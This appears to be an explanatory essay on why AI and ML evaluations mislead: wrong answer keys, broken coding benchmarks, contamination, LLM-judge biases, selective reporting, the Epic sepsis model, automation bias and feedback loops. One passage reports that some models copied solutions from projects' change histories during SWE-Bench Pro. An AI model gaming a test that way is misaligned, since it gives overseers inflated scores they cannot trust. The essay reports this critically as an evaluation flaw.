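Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and 50 of them have wrong reference answers. Model A answers 96 per cent of the other 950 questions correctly and never matches a wrong reference answer. Model B answers 94 per cent of those 950 questions correctly, but it matches the wrong reference answer on 25 of the 50.

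| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches on the 950 sound questions | 912 | 893 |
| Matches on the 50 questions with wrong reference answers | 0 | 25 |
| Score | 912 | 918 |

The worse model leads by six points. If *w* is the share of wrong reference answers, then

score = (1 − *w*) × accuracy on sound questions + *w* × rate of matching wrong answers

Model B loses 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019 on the first term and gains 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 on the second.

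If no model reproduced the errors in a test's answer key, the errors would lower every score but leave the ranking unchanged. *Jais 3* (2026) mentions an Arabic exam on which such errors limit the achievable score to about 96 per cent. The ranking changes only when some models reproduce the errors more often than others. A model can learn to reproduce them from training data with the same labelling mistakes, or by memorising the test's answers.

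Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten popular test sets of images, text and audio. They flagged doubtful labels by confident learning, which compares labels with a model's predictions. Five online workers then checked each flagged example, or a sample of them for the two largest sets, and confirmed about half as errors. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3 per cent and ranged from 0.15 per cent for a set of handwritten digits to 10.1 per cent for a set of quick drawings.

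Correcting the labels in ImageNet hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 models, but it drastically changed their ranking on the 1,428 images for which the workers agreed on a different label. There, NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, and ResNet-18, a much smaller one, rose from last to first.

Some of this reversal follows from how the researchers chose the images. A model that matches a wrong label necessarily fails once someone corrects that label. An image also entered this group only if the workers preferred the label suggested by another network, ResNet-50, and this rule gave similar networks an advantage. Large networks plausibly do learn labelling mistakes, but the reversal is weaker evidence of this than it looks.

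The workers spent about 5 seconds on each label, while experts who reviewed a sample spent 67. At those rates, five workers could check ImageNet's 5,440 flagged images in about 38 hours of combined work, while one expert would need about 930 hours to check all 50,000 images. But checking only the flagged images misses many problems. The experts found a problem with 16 per cent of the unflagged images they sampled, most often that a second label was also correct.

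### Correct answers marked wrong

Benchmarks for language models have similar faults. *Jais 3* cites an estimate by Aryo Gema and colleagues that 6.49 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, contain errors. These errors were enough to change model rankings in the worst-affected subjects.

Jais 3's developers saved work by reviewing only the questions that at least one strong model got wrong. This method misses any wrong reference answer that every model reproduces, so using several models helps. In the example above, reviewing model A's failures would uncover all 50 wrong reference answers, but reviewing model B's would uncover only 25.

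Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review six benchmarks. Of 308 apparent model errors, they attributed 194 to faulty questions or reference answers, 95 to the grading and only 19 to the model. One grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the reference answer was the same value written in a different form, √6*P*/18. The table shows scores for GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, on four of the benchmarks.

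| Benchmark | Questions before and after review | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100, 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| HLE-Physics | 202, 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |

On the first three benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions that the model had failed on every attempt in a separate run, and removed the faulty ones. Removing 86 failed questions from HLE-Physics could by itself raise a score of 47.3 per cent to about 82 per cent. The higher score therefore depends on whether the physicists judged those 86 questions correctly, and no one checked the questions the model had passed for faults. The evidence from CMT-Benchmark is stronger because the physicists reviewed all 50 questions and repaired 29 instead of removing them.

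Even specialists make mistakes when they write new test questions. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to solve nearly 90 per cent of them. The researchers gave the model the experts' solutions and asked where it had gone wrong. It replied that the errors were in the solutions. The experts checked and corrected their work, and Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

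This review, too, started from the model's apparent failures. A model is unlikely to match a wrong solution by chance, because the answers are numbers that are hard to guess. But some of the physicists had used AI tools to work out their solutions, so a model could have made the same mistake and matched a wrong reference answer.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, describe a way to find suspicious answers without first asking experts. They recorded which of 114 models matched the reference answer to each of about 21,000 questions, then fitted this curve to each question:

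chance of a match = *c* + (*d* − *c*)/(1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is a model's general ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* sets how steep the curve is. The chance that a model matches the reference answer moves from *c* for very weak models to *d* for very strong ones. Land and Bikel fitted the curve once with *d* = 1 and once with *d* = 0. If *d* = 0 fits better, stronger models are less likely to match the reference answer, which suggests that the reference answer is wrong.

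Of the 200 most suspicious answers, 95 per cent were wrong. But that figure relies on a language model that combined the judgements of several strong models, so it partly measures how much such models agree. If the strongest models share a misconception, the method will flag a correct answer. The check takes little extra work when the models' results already exist, but an expert should still review the flagged questions.

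### Coding tests that reject working code

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real faults in software. Each of its 500 tasks gives the model a project's code and a description of a problem, and hidden tests then check whether the model's changes fixed it. The benchmark is a corrected version of an older one, and three software developers reviewed each task. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, previously estimated an error rate of 5 to 10 per cent, but its page *SWE-bench Verified* now marks the benchmark as "Flawed".

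OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a more thorough audit. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4 per cent). In 49 of these, the hidden tests required particular implementation details. One required a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so a working fix that used another name would fail. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

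The figure of 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that a model had trouble with. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4 per cent of the full benchmark, and the audit did not cover 362 of the 500 tasks.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Five engineers then reviewed each of these and judged 249 to be broken. In a parallel review, AI agents and a researcher counted 200 broken tasks, so OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, found that 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks were unsolvable as written.

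Some of the faults raise scores instead of lowering them. On 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The best models passed 80.3 per cent of the tasks, so if about 30 per cent are broken, the models must have passed some of the broken ones.

These audits required at least 828 individual reviews for the first benchmark and 1,430 for the second. Automated checks can reduce the work. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an auditing program found more major faults on nearly every benchmark when it examined records of models' attempts as well as the tasks themselves. Removing the flagged tasks changed how models ranked on public leaderboards.

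### Test questions in the training data

Language models train on so much public text that their training data may include a benchmark's questions and answers. This form of leakage, called contamination, can happen even when developers keep the training and test files separate, because copies of the questions may be elsewhere on the web.

Faulty tests can help expose contamination. OpenAI became suspicious when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task required a parameter called "edit_only", which its description didn't specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that a particular version of the software had introduced this parameter.

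To check more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task. GPT-5 knew the official solution and had 15 turns to draw out details. Another model rated how much the answers revealed, and a further check on the strongest cases made sure that GPT-5 had not given too much away. Each of the three questioned models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, supplied details of the description and the fix, including line numbers.

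This check shows that a model has seen a task, but not how much seeing it raised the model's score. A model can also benefit from training on a task it can't recite.

Wrong reference answers provide another clue, because a model is unlikely to reproduce many of them unless it has learned them. Land and Bikel found a real counterpart to model B in Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model that scores other models' answers. It agreed with 78 per cent of the wrong answers they detected, compared with 38 per cent for similar models. It may have trained on the test questions by accident, since its training data included 40 million pairs of answers drawn from public collections, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to those benchmarks. The results don't show which explanation is correct.

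The most direct way to measure the effect is to write new questions of the same kind. Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of 500 public questions correctly and 80 per cent of 500 new ones. The standard error of the difference is about 2.2 percentage points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the new questions might be harder, so the team can also give both sets to an older model that finished training before the public questions appeared. If that model also does worse on the new set, the new questions are probably harder.

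New questions are hard to produce. The physicists who contributed to TheoPhysEval had to give up a possible publication or do a small research project for the test. Such questions can also lose their value once the test is public. Suvrat Raju, who led the project, told Kagan-Kans that there would be no second version.

A model that can look up the answers during a test can score well without having memorized them. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. Epoch AI deletes the later history before each SWE-bench Verified task and blocks network access. Both precautions take little effort, but evaluators have to think of them before running the test.

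### Metrics that hide failures

A test with perfect questions and answers can still mislead if the team summarises the results badly. Suppose a bank tests two models on 1,000 loans, 100 of which went bad. One model predicts repayment every time. The other flags 120 loans as risky and is right about half of them.

| | Always predicts repayment | Flags 120 loans |
|---|---|---|
| Bad loans caught, out of 100 | 0 | 60 |
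| Good loans wrongly flagged, out of 900 | 0 | 60 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 77% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad loans that the model catches and the share of good loans that it correctly leaves alone. Unlike ordinary accuracy, it shows that the first model is useless. Here it also gives a missed bad loan nine times the weight of a wrongly flagged good one, which may not suit the bank. If a default costs £5,000 and turning away a good customer costs £500, the first model's mistakes cost £500,000 and the second's £230,000. If the bank can estimate the cost of each kind of mistake, comparing total costs is usually the best way to choose between models.

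The AUC misses a different kind of error, because it depends only on how a model ranks cases. If a model predicts twice everyone's true risk of default, 10 per cent instead of 5 and 40 instead of 20, its AUC is the same as if the predictions were correct. But a bank using the model will refuse many customers it should accept. The bank can find the error by grouping people by predicted risk and comparing each group's average prediction with the share who defaulted.

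These checks need enough rare cases. If the model catches about 60 per cent of bad loans, the bank needs roughly 370 bad loans to measure that share to within 5 percentage points. At a default rate of 10 per cent, it would have to follow about 3,700 loans.

A language model's score can depend heavily on the choice of metric. After correction, GPT-5.6-Sol answered 91.4 per cent of the HLE-Physics questions correctly at least once in four attempts, but its average score per attempt was 78.7 per cent. The first figure is useful to someone who can easily recognise a correct answer among four, while the average is better for someone who will ask once and rely on the reply.

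### When a benchmark measures something else

A high score on a "reasoning" benchmark is evidence that a model reasons well only if the test has construct validity, meaning that it measures the intended ability. Arithmetic word problems, for example, also test reading, and a model may do well on them because it has learned their usual forms.

In 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues published a review in which 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that many benchmarks targeted a vaguely defined or disputed ability, or used tasks that didn't represent the intended ability well. They advised defining the ability first, choosing tasks that cover it, and then examining the models' errors to see what the test measures. This requires specialists in the subject, but it takes much less work before the questions are written than afterwards.

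SWE-bench Verified again provides an example. Its score measures how often a model's code passes the hidden tests, but many people want to know how often a project would accept the code. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the two. METR had project maintainers review code that had passed the tests, and found that they would reject many of the changes. The review sensibly included the original human fixes, since maintainers might reject some of those too. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, so the rejection rate for current models may be quite different.

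A benchmark can also test the right ability on cases that don't represent the target population, which Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski call "evaluation bias". All the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 open-source Python projects, so a company that works in another language should be cautious about relying on the scores. It can instead write a small test from its own past work. A trial in real use is better still, though slower and riskier.

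### Language models as judges

Essays and advice written by a language model are hard to mark automatically against a fixed answer, so developers often ask another language model to judge them. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues measured three systematic errors in such judges.

When researchers swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65 per cent of the time, and an early version of Claude only 24 per cent. When they padded answers by repeating points in different words, GPT-4 wrongly preferred the padded version in 9 per cent of cases, and the other two judges did so in 91 per cent. GPT-4 and Claude also seemed to favour their own answers compared with human judges, although the researchers thought they had too little data to be sure.

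To check for order bias, the team can run every comparison in both orders and count a tie if the verdict changes, which doubles the number of judgements. To correct for length bias, it can estimate how the judge would have voted if both answers had been equally long. Yann Dubois and colleagues showed in 2024 that, on a popular benchmark, asking a model to be wordier raised its win rate against its own normal answers from 50 to 64 per cent, and asking it to be concise lowered it to 23 per cent. Their correction needs no extra judgements, but it can remove credit for useful detail as well as for padding.

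A judge's preference for its own answers is harder to interpret, because its answers may really be better. In 2025, Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues tested judges on questions with known answers. Strong models often preferred their own answers because those were correct, but they also tended to prefer their own incorrect answers. Using a judge from another company takes little effort and removes the most obvious conflict of interest, though models trained on similar text can still have similar preferences.

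These judges are old, and current models are far more capable, but newer judges still disagree. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit in which three models reviewed 450 suspicious labels in a public test set of human preferences. Gemini 3.1 Pro considered 191 labels wrong. At least two of the models agreed that 118 were wrong, and all three agreed on only 38. The models differed mainly in how readily they called a label wrong.

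Judges can all agree and still be wrong, as human annotators can. *OpenProblemBench* (2026), which uses language models to assess attempts at unsolved problems in mathematics and physics, acknowledges that its judges may share errors. Experts have to mark a random sample, including cases on which the judges agree, to measure how often the judges accept a wrong solution or reject a correct one. The team can then use those marks to correct the average score, as it would for labels from a language model.

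Some teams avoid using a judge. Chandra and colleagues rewrote their physics problems so that every answer was a number, because a judge comparing formulas could have made mistakes. Numeric answers were easy to mark, but rewriting the problems took extra work and excluded questions whose answers can't be numbers.

An automatic judge's mistakes can also carry over into later evaluations. Land and Bikel found a benchmark question about business etiquette in Japan whose reference answer wrongly says that women should take the lead in meetings. They traced the error to an older automatic judge that favoured wordy answers. Anyone who uses that benchmark to choose a new judge will reward models that make the same mistake.

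### Choosing which results to report

A developer who tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best result will overstate how good the model is, even if each test is unbiased. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and random error gives each measured score a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest of the 27 scores will be about 20 points above the true value. Repeating the exercise would produce a similar overestimate each time, so the error is systematic even though it comes from random errors in the scores.

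*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Shivalika Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that something similar happened on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. The website's operators disputed parts of the analysis. Some of the gain may be real, because versions of a model differ in quality. The developer can check by testing the chosen version again on new questions or with new voters, and should publish the second score even if it is lower.

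Developers should test the same version of a model that they release. In April 2025, Meta promoted Llama 4 with the Chatbot Arena score of an experimental version tuned for conversation. The public version later ranked far lower.

Evaluators also choose the software around a model, which can affect its score. R&D World's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* reports that the model did almost perfectly with a custom adapter, which is extra software connecting it to the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, an interactive reasoning benchmark. Scores with and without an adapter can both be useful, but comparing one model with an adapter to another without one would be misleading. After Epoch AI improved its test software in February 2026, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose significantly, so it gave the new results a separate version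 number.

Developers have also used different sets of tasks. OpenAI reported GPT-5's score on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and Anthropic reported Claude 3.7 Sonnet's on 489, because some tasks wouldn't run reliably on their systems. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks for the same reason. Leaving out those 16 could change a score by up to 3.2 percentage points, but in the case Epoch AI checked, the difference was only 0.1.

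Readers can't correct for results that developers don't report. Developers could help by announcing the model version, questions and software before the test, and stating afterwards how many versions they tried. This takes almost no computing, but developers would lose a marketing advantage, so they may not do it unless the organisation running the benchmark insists.

### What error bars leave out

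Published scores sometimes come with error bars, which are useful but cover only random error, or how much the result might vary by chance. In Bean and colleagues' review, only about 16 per cent of the benchmark papers used statistical tests to compare models.

For a score *p* on *n* questions, the standard error is roughly √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 questions, it is about 0.9 percentage points for both models A and B in the earlier example, so B's lead of 0.6 points could easily be chance. If the test had 100,000 questions and the same share of wrong reference answers, the standard error would be 0.09 points. B's lead would then be nearly five times the standard error of the difference, and a careful statistician who trusted the reference answers would conclude that B was better, even though it is the worse model.

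GPT-6 Astra's score of 49 out of 50 on TheoPhysEval has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 89 to 100 per cent, which allows for the small number of questions. An interval calculated before the experts corrected their solutions would not have indicated that the solutions were wrong.

Repeating a test can help separate systematic from random error. *MedPhysBench* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna the same 600 questions on medical physics on two consecutive days. The model scored 93.5 per cent and then 92.5 per cent, a difference chance can easily explain. But of the 39 questions it failed on the first day, it failed 20 again on the second. If the failures had been independent of the question, only about three would have recurred. In 12 of the 20 cases, the model gave the same wrong value both times.

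A third run would probably produce many of the same failures, and averaging the runs would not remove them. Someone has to read the answers to find out whether the error is in the model's answer or the reference answer. A medical physicist could manage this for 20 questions. At least a random sample of the 561 questions that the model passed the first time also needs checking, since a wrong answer that matches a wrong reference answer is scored as correct.

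## Using the model and collecting new data from its use

A model that has passed its tests can still go wrong in use. Conditions may differ from those in the test data, or the tests may never have measured what users needed. People's decisions about what to do with the model's output also affect the records that developers later use to judge and retrain the model.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of American hospitals use medical records software from Epic Systems. In 2018, Epic released a model to warn staff about sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed the model on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis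 Prediction Model*.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model scored each patient every 15 minutes, and the study counted a score of 6 or more as an alert. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the study found an AUC of 0.63.

| Hospital stays | Sepsis | No sepsis |
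|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67 per cent of the sepsis cases, and only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of the patients it caught. Only 183 of the 6,971 alerts, or one in 38, were for a patient with sepsis whose treatment was late.

### Distribution shift or a flawed evaluation

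In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, traced this case to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and set its onset when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The evaluation therefore measured how well the model predicted sepsis that doctors had recognised, at the time they recognised it. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's suspicion could raise the score. A 2026 review, *From Integrated Care to Learning Systems*, instead treats the case as a lesson about distribution shift, a natural guess since Epic built the model at other hospitals several years earlier.

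A later study of 77,000 adults at the same hospital supports Singh's explanation. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) gives these results:

| Predictions included | AUC |
|---|---|
| All predictions during the stay | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those before anyone ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

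The model and the hospital were the same each time, so differences between hospitals can't explain the fall. With every prediction included, the model did slightly better in Michigan than Epic had reported. Most of the gap therefore probably came from the original evaluation, which would have been misleading even if patients were alike everywhere.

Differences between hospitals still affect how well the Epic sepsis model performs. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other outside tests of the model found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

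The arrival of COVID-19 was a much clearer case of distribution shift. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Patient numbers fell from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, so the share of patients with an alert went from 9 to 21 per cent. Nurses at Michigan complained, and the hospital paused the alerts.

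Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, which removed many of their healthier patients. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, this alone would have raised the share to 953/6,634, or 14 per cent. The rest of the increase must have come from the remaining patients. Many of them were very ill, so the extra alerts may have been correct, but the researchers didn't measure accuracy. A jump in alerts is a good reason to check a model, but it doesn't show that the model has become less accurate.

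Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It predicts sepsis under a clinical definition, and hospitals can tune it on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The new version's AUC fell only slightly when the researchers ignored predictions made after doctors first suspected sepsis.

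False alarms remain common. At a threshold that caught 60 per cent of cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 out of 100 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copies another's threshold could get far too many or far too few alerts. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old one.

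### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

Even an accurate model can make decisions worse if people trust it when it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. Forty-four doctors with 20 hours of training in AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70 per cent did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases in which they were planted, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points on average.

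Experience only partly protects people from being misled by a model's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were always correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest.

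Some doctors who agree with a wrong suggestion would have made the same mistake without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) accounted for this by generating suggestions in every consultation but showing them in only some. When the main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it agreed with it 55.8 per cent of the time, while doctors who couldn't see it reached the same wrong diagnosis 38.8 per cent of the time. The difference could be due to chance, as the study had only 13 doctors. Overall, doctors did better with the assistant, listing the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 per cent of the difficult cases, compared with 62.3 per cent without it.

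Whether advice helps on balance depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose doctors are right 80 per cent of the time alone, 90 per cent with correct advice and 50 per cent with wrong advice. If a share *w* of the advice is wrong, their accuracy is

0.9(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.9 − 0.4*w*

The advice helps as long as *w* is below 25 per cent. But a model with a systematic error might be wrong for 5 per cent of all patients and 40 per cent of those with a particular skin colour or rare disease. With its advice, doctors would do better overall but worse for that group.

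One remedy is to show users how much to trust each recommendation. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial of this approach with 72 doctors. Half the doctors saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. Half the recommendations contained planted errors, and the doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The light would falsely reassure doctors about any mistake that all the models shared.

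People can also fail to use good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 doctors access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that these doctors scored 76 per cent and the others 74, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Testing only the model would have greatly overstated how much it helped the doctors.

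These experiments used simulated cases, often with far more errors than a good current model makes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics where a program couldn't distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This is some evidence that doctors weren't copying the chatbot's output wholesale. The trial included no planted errors, so it doesn't show what doctors do when the chatbot is wrong.

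A third problem is off-label use, in which people apply a model to a decision it wasn't built for. For example, a judge might set the length of a sentence using a score that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending before trial. The score could be accurate and still not help the judge choose a sentence, since it doesn't estimate how a longer sentence would change the person's behaviour. Sellers can encourage such mistakes by being vague about what a model is for. *How AI should be used in radiology* found that many commercial products had incomplete or ambiguous statements of their intended use.

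### How a feedback loop grows

A model in use can change the labels that people later judge it by. In the 2026 sepsis study, a patient counted as having a suspected infection only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to do both for someone whose organs were failing for another reason. The records would then show sepsis, and a false alarm would count as a correct one. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no significant change in recorded sepsis after the new version arrived. But the hospitals had already been using the old version's alerts, so the earlier records could contain the same error.

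Predictive policing software, which uses crime records to decide where to send officers, can produce a stronger feedback loop. Suppose districts A and B have the same crime rate, and an officer who visits either one finds a crime on half of all days. The records start with 11 crimes in A and 10 in B, and only crimes that officers find are added. If the officer always goes to the district with more recorded crime, A will have about 61 records after 100 days and B will still have 10. A's share of recorded crime will have grown from 52 to 86 per cent, even though the two districts have the same crime rate.

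Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied a milder rule, under which the officer picks a district at random in proportion to its records. Let *n*ᴬ and *n*ᴮ be the numbers of records so far, and *r*ᴬ and *r*ᴮ the chances of finding a crime on a visit. Then

chance that the next record comes from A = *n*ᴬ*r*ᴬ/(*n*ᴬ*r*ᴬ + *n*ᴮ*r*ᴮ)

If the crime rates are equal, they cancel, and this chance is A's current share of the records. Nothing pulls the split back towards 50:50, so early chance differences persist. The researchers show that A's share settles at a random value, drawn from a Beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of records. With one record in each district at the start, every final split is equally likely, so there is a 50 per cent chance that one district ends up with more than three quarters of the patrols.

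Small real differences in crime grow into large differences in patrols. If officers find crime on 10 per cent of visits to A and 11 per cent of visits to B, B's share of new records is always a little higher than its share of old ones. Eventually nearly all patrols go to B, although a split in proportion to crime would send only 52 per cent there.

Ensign and colleagues correct this by discarding records from each district in proportion to how often officers go there. Suppose officers spend 900 of 1,000 days in district A and 100 in district B, and find a crime on 20 per cent of days in both. They record 180 crimes in A and 20 in B. Dropping 90 per cent of A's records and 10 per cent of B's leaves 18 in each. The police can instead keep every record and divide each district's total by its share of patrols, which gives 200 in each. This works like weighting survey answers by the inverse of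 the chance of selection, and likewise can't correct for a district that officers never visit.

In simulations with data from Oakland, California, the uncorrected rule eventually sent every patrol to the busier of two districts, which should have received 56.7 per cent of them. The corrected rule came close to that share. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not remove it. The correction assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they stop people more readily in one district for the same conduct, the corrected records will still overstate crime there.

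### Training on the output of earlier models

Developers of language models face a related loop, because the web text they train on now includes a lot of text that earlier models wrote. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines *model collapse* as the decline in performance when successive models train on more and more generated data. In the cases of collapse that *SynthSentry* (2026) reports, image generators deteriorated visibly, code models got worse, and language models stayed fluent but became less accurate about facts.

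When models are trained on text generated by earlier models, rare kinds of text disappear first. Suppose each model trains only on 1,000 documents generated by the previous model, and each document has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in a rare dialect. The chance that none of them is in the dialect is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If none is, the next model has no examples of the dialect to train on, and no later model can recover it from generated text.

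Keeping the original data prevents most of this damage. Suppose each generation estimates an average from a batch of numbers, and the first estimate, from real data, has variance *v*. If the second generation uses only numbers generated around that estimate, it adds a fresh sampling error of the same size, for a total of 2*v*. After *k* generations the variance is *kv*. Now suppose every generation keeps all the earlier batches and adds one. The new batch is only 1/*k* of the data, so its sampling error adds *v*/*k*². The total can never exceed

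*v*(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = *v*π²/6 ≈ 1.64*v*

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) takes its title from this limit. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) likewise found that models collapsed when generated data replaced the real data, but not when the two accumulated together. The generated numbers in the example still did some harm, because the real ones alone would have given a variance of *v*.

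*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues that mixing real and generated data doesn't solve the problem unless the generated share shrinks towards zero. Both results can be right. If a tenth of the data always comes from a model whose figures are 5 points too high, the estimate is 0.5 points too high. That error doesn't grow with each generation, but collecting more of the same mixture won't remove it. The reassuring results also depend on the kind of model. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data works under standard statistical assumptions, and constructs cases where those assumptions don't hold and collapse is very fast.

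Developers can also check generated data before training on it. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a verified subset worked much better than the unfiltered data, and sometimes better than a full set of human writing. This works best where checking is reliable, as with computer code, which developers can test by running it.

### A randomised trial in use

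The strongest check on a model in use is to randomly assign people to care with or without it and compare their outcomes. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, and the result includes the effects of staff following or ignoring the model.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial of breast cancer screening, with 105,934 women in Sweden. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual. In the other, AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and helped them spot suspicious areas.

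| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. This is a good outcome to measure because a cancer that causes symptoms later can expose a mistake that both the AI and the radiologists made. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers ruled out an increase of more than 20 per cent, as they had set out to do, but did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

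The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but harder to interpret. Based on the published rates, screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, while interval cancers fell by only about 11. The next screening would probably have found some of the additional cancers, and some might never have caused harm. The trial didn't measure whether fewer women died.

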